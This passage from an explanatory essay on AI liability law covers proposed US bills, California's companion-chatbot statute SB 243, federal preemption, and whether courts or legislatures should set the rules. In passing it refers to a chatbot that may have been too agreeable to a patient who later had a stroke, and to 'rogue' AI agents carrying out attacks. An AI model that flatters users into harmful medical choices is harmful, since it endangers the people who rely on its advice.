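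Other proposals are narrower. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October 2026, would make it easier for people other than the user to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That could help the cyclist whom Keller hit. Hawley also plans a bill to make companies liable for attacks by AI agents, though this puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

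California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator of a "companion chatbot" to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably think otherwise. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, which must include referring users in crisis to a helpline. It has extra duties towards users it knows are minors. People injured by a violation can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees.

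The attorney's fees could matter most, because a lawyer with a strong but small claim would no longer depend on a share of the damages. A lawyer who lost would still earn nothing. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. The minimum damages for 300 conversations without a required referral would be $300,000 if a court counted each one separately, but $1,000 if it treated them as one continuing violation.

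A general-purpose chatbot may well qualify as a companion, because the definition covers systems capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship. The statute exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game bots that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. A chatbot that people use for almost anything fits none of these exemptions. None of the statute's duties concerns medical advice, so it would help Keller little, but it preserves claims under other laws. Another California statute, AB 316, prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, though the company can still dispute causation.

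California's companion chatbot law gives individuals a right to sue, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* attributes much of the attention the law has received to that right. New York also has a companion chatbot law, but it leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

Congress could override laws like these. A Senate draft from September 2026 would do so and create a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The duty would target "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*), so it might not cover one patient's stroke. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would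 be rewritten (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, The Next Web, October 2026).

The wording of any federal law overriding state AI laws could decide whether Keller has a case. In Rose Cipollone's tobacco case, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state "requirements" also blocked some claims for damages. A loosely worded AI override could likewise block claims under judge-made injury law. Congress may not agree on an override, however. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

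### Judges or legislators

The argument for leaving the rules to judges is that they see what happened before they decide. California's legislators wrote a statute about companionship and suicide because they knew of those cases, and it doesn't cover a patient who asks about blood clots. A trial judge's mistake also binds only the parties, whereas a bad statute binds everyone until legislators amend it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the taskforce relied on this flexibility when it concluded that English courts could extend existing rules to AI by analogy.

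Judges can develop the law only if enough cases reach them. The Law Commission notes that Britain's product liability statute has produced little reported case law in almost 40 years. In the United States, cases that might have produced a ruling keep settling. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that the present "patchy and confused" law would leave some people without redress. It also objected that AI developers can pass liability on to the often weaker businesses that use their systems.

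Statutes also give companies notice. Manufacturers in the EU had more than two years to prepare for the directive. A court's ruling normally applies to what the defendant has already done, so a company could learn in 2028 that the model it has sold since 2024 is legally a product. Legislators can also consult engineers and psychiatrists whom neither side in a lawsuit is paying.

Legislators also hear from lobbyists. An earlier version of California's SB 243 included independent audits and a ban on reward systems that foster addictive use, according to a California Legislature analysis. An industry coalition led by TechNet opposed the bill, and the version that passed contains neither measure.

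On balance, legislators are better placed to decide whether software is a product, because the answer depends on who should bear the cost of injuries rather than on one claimant's circumstances. Courts should decide whether a chatbot was too agreeable to a particular patient. The EU roughly follows this division, although recital 13 leaves judges more to decide than its drafters may have intended.

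Lawsuits can also prompt legislation. Garcia told the US Senate about her son in September 2025, the month Durbin and Hawley introduced their bill, and she supported SB 243 in California. But legislators may instead take a claim away. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge ruled that an online service could be liable as the publisher of a user's libel because it moderated its message boards. The ruling bound no other court, but Congress passed Section 230 the next year, largely to reverse it. In 2005, after dozens of cities had sued gun manufacturers, Congress barred most such suits, including some already under way. If lawyers win a broad ruling against an AI company, the industry will probably ask Congress for similar protection.
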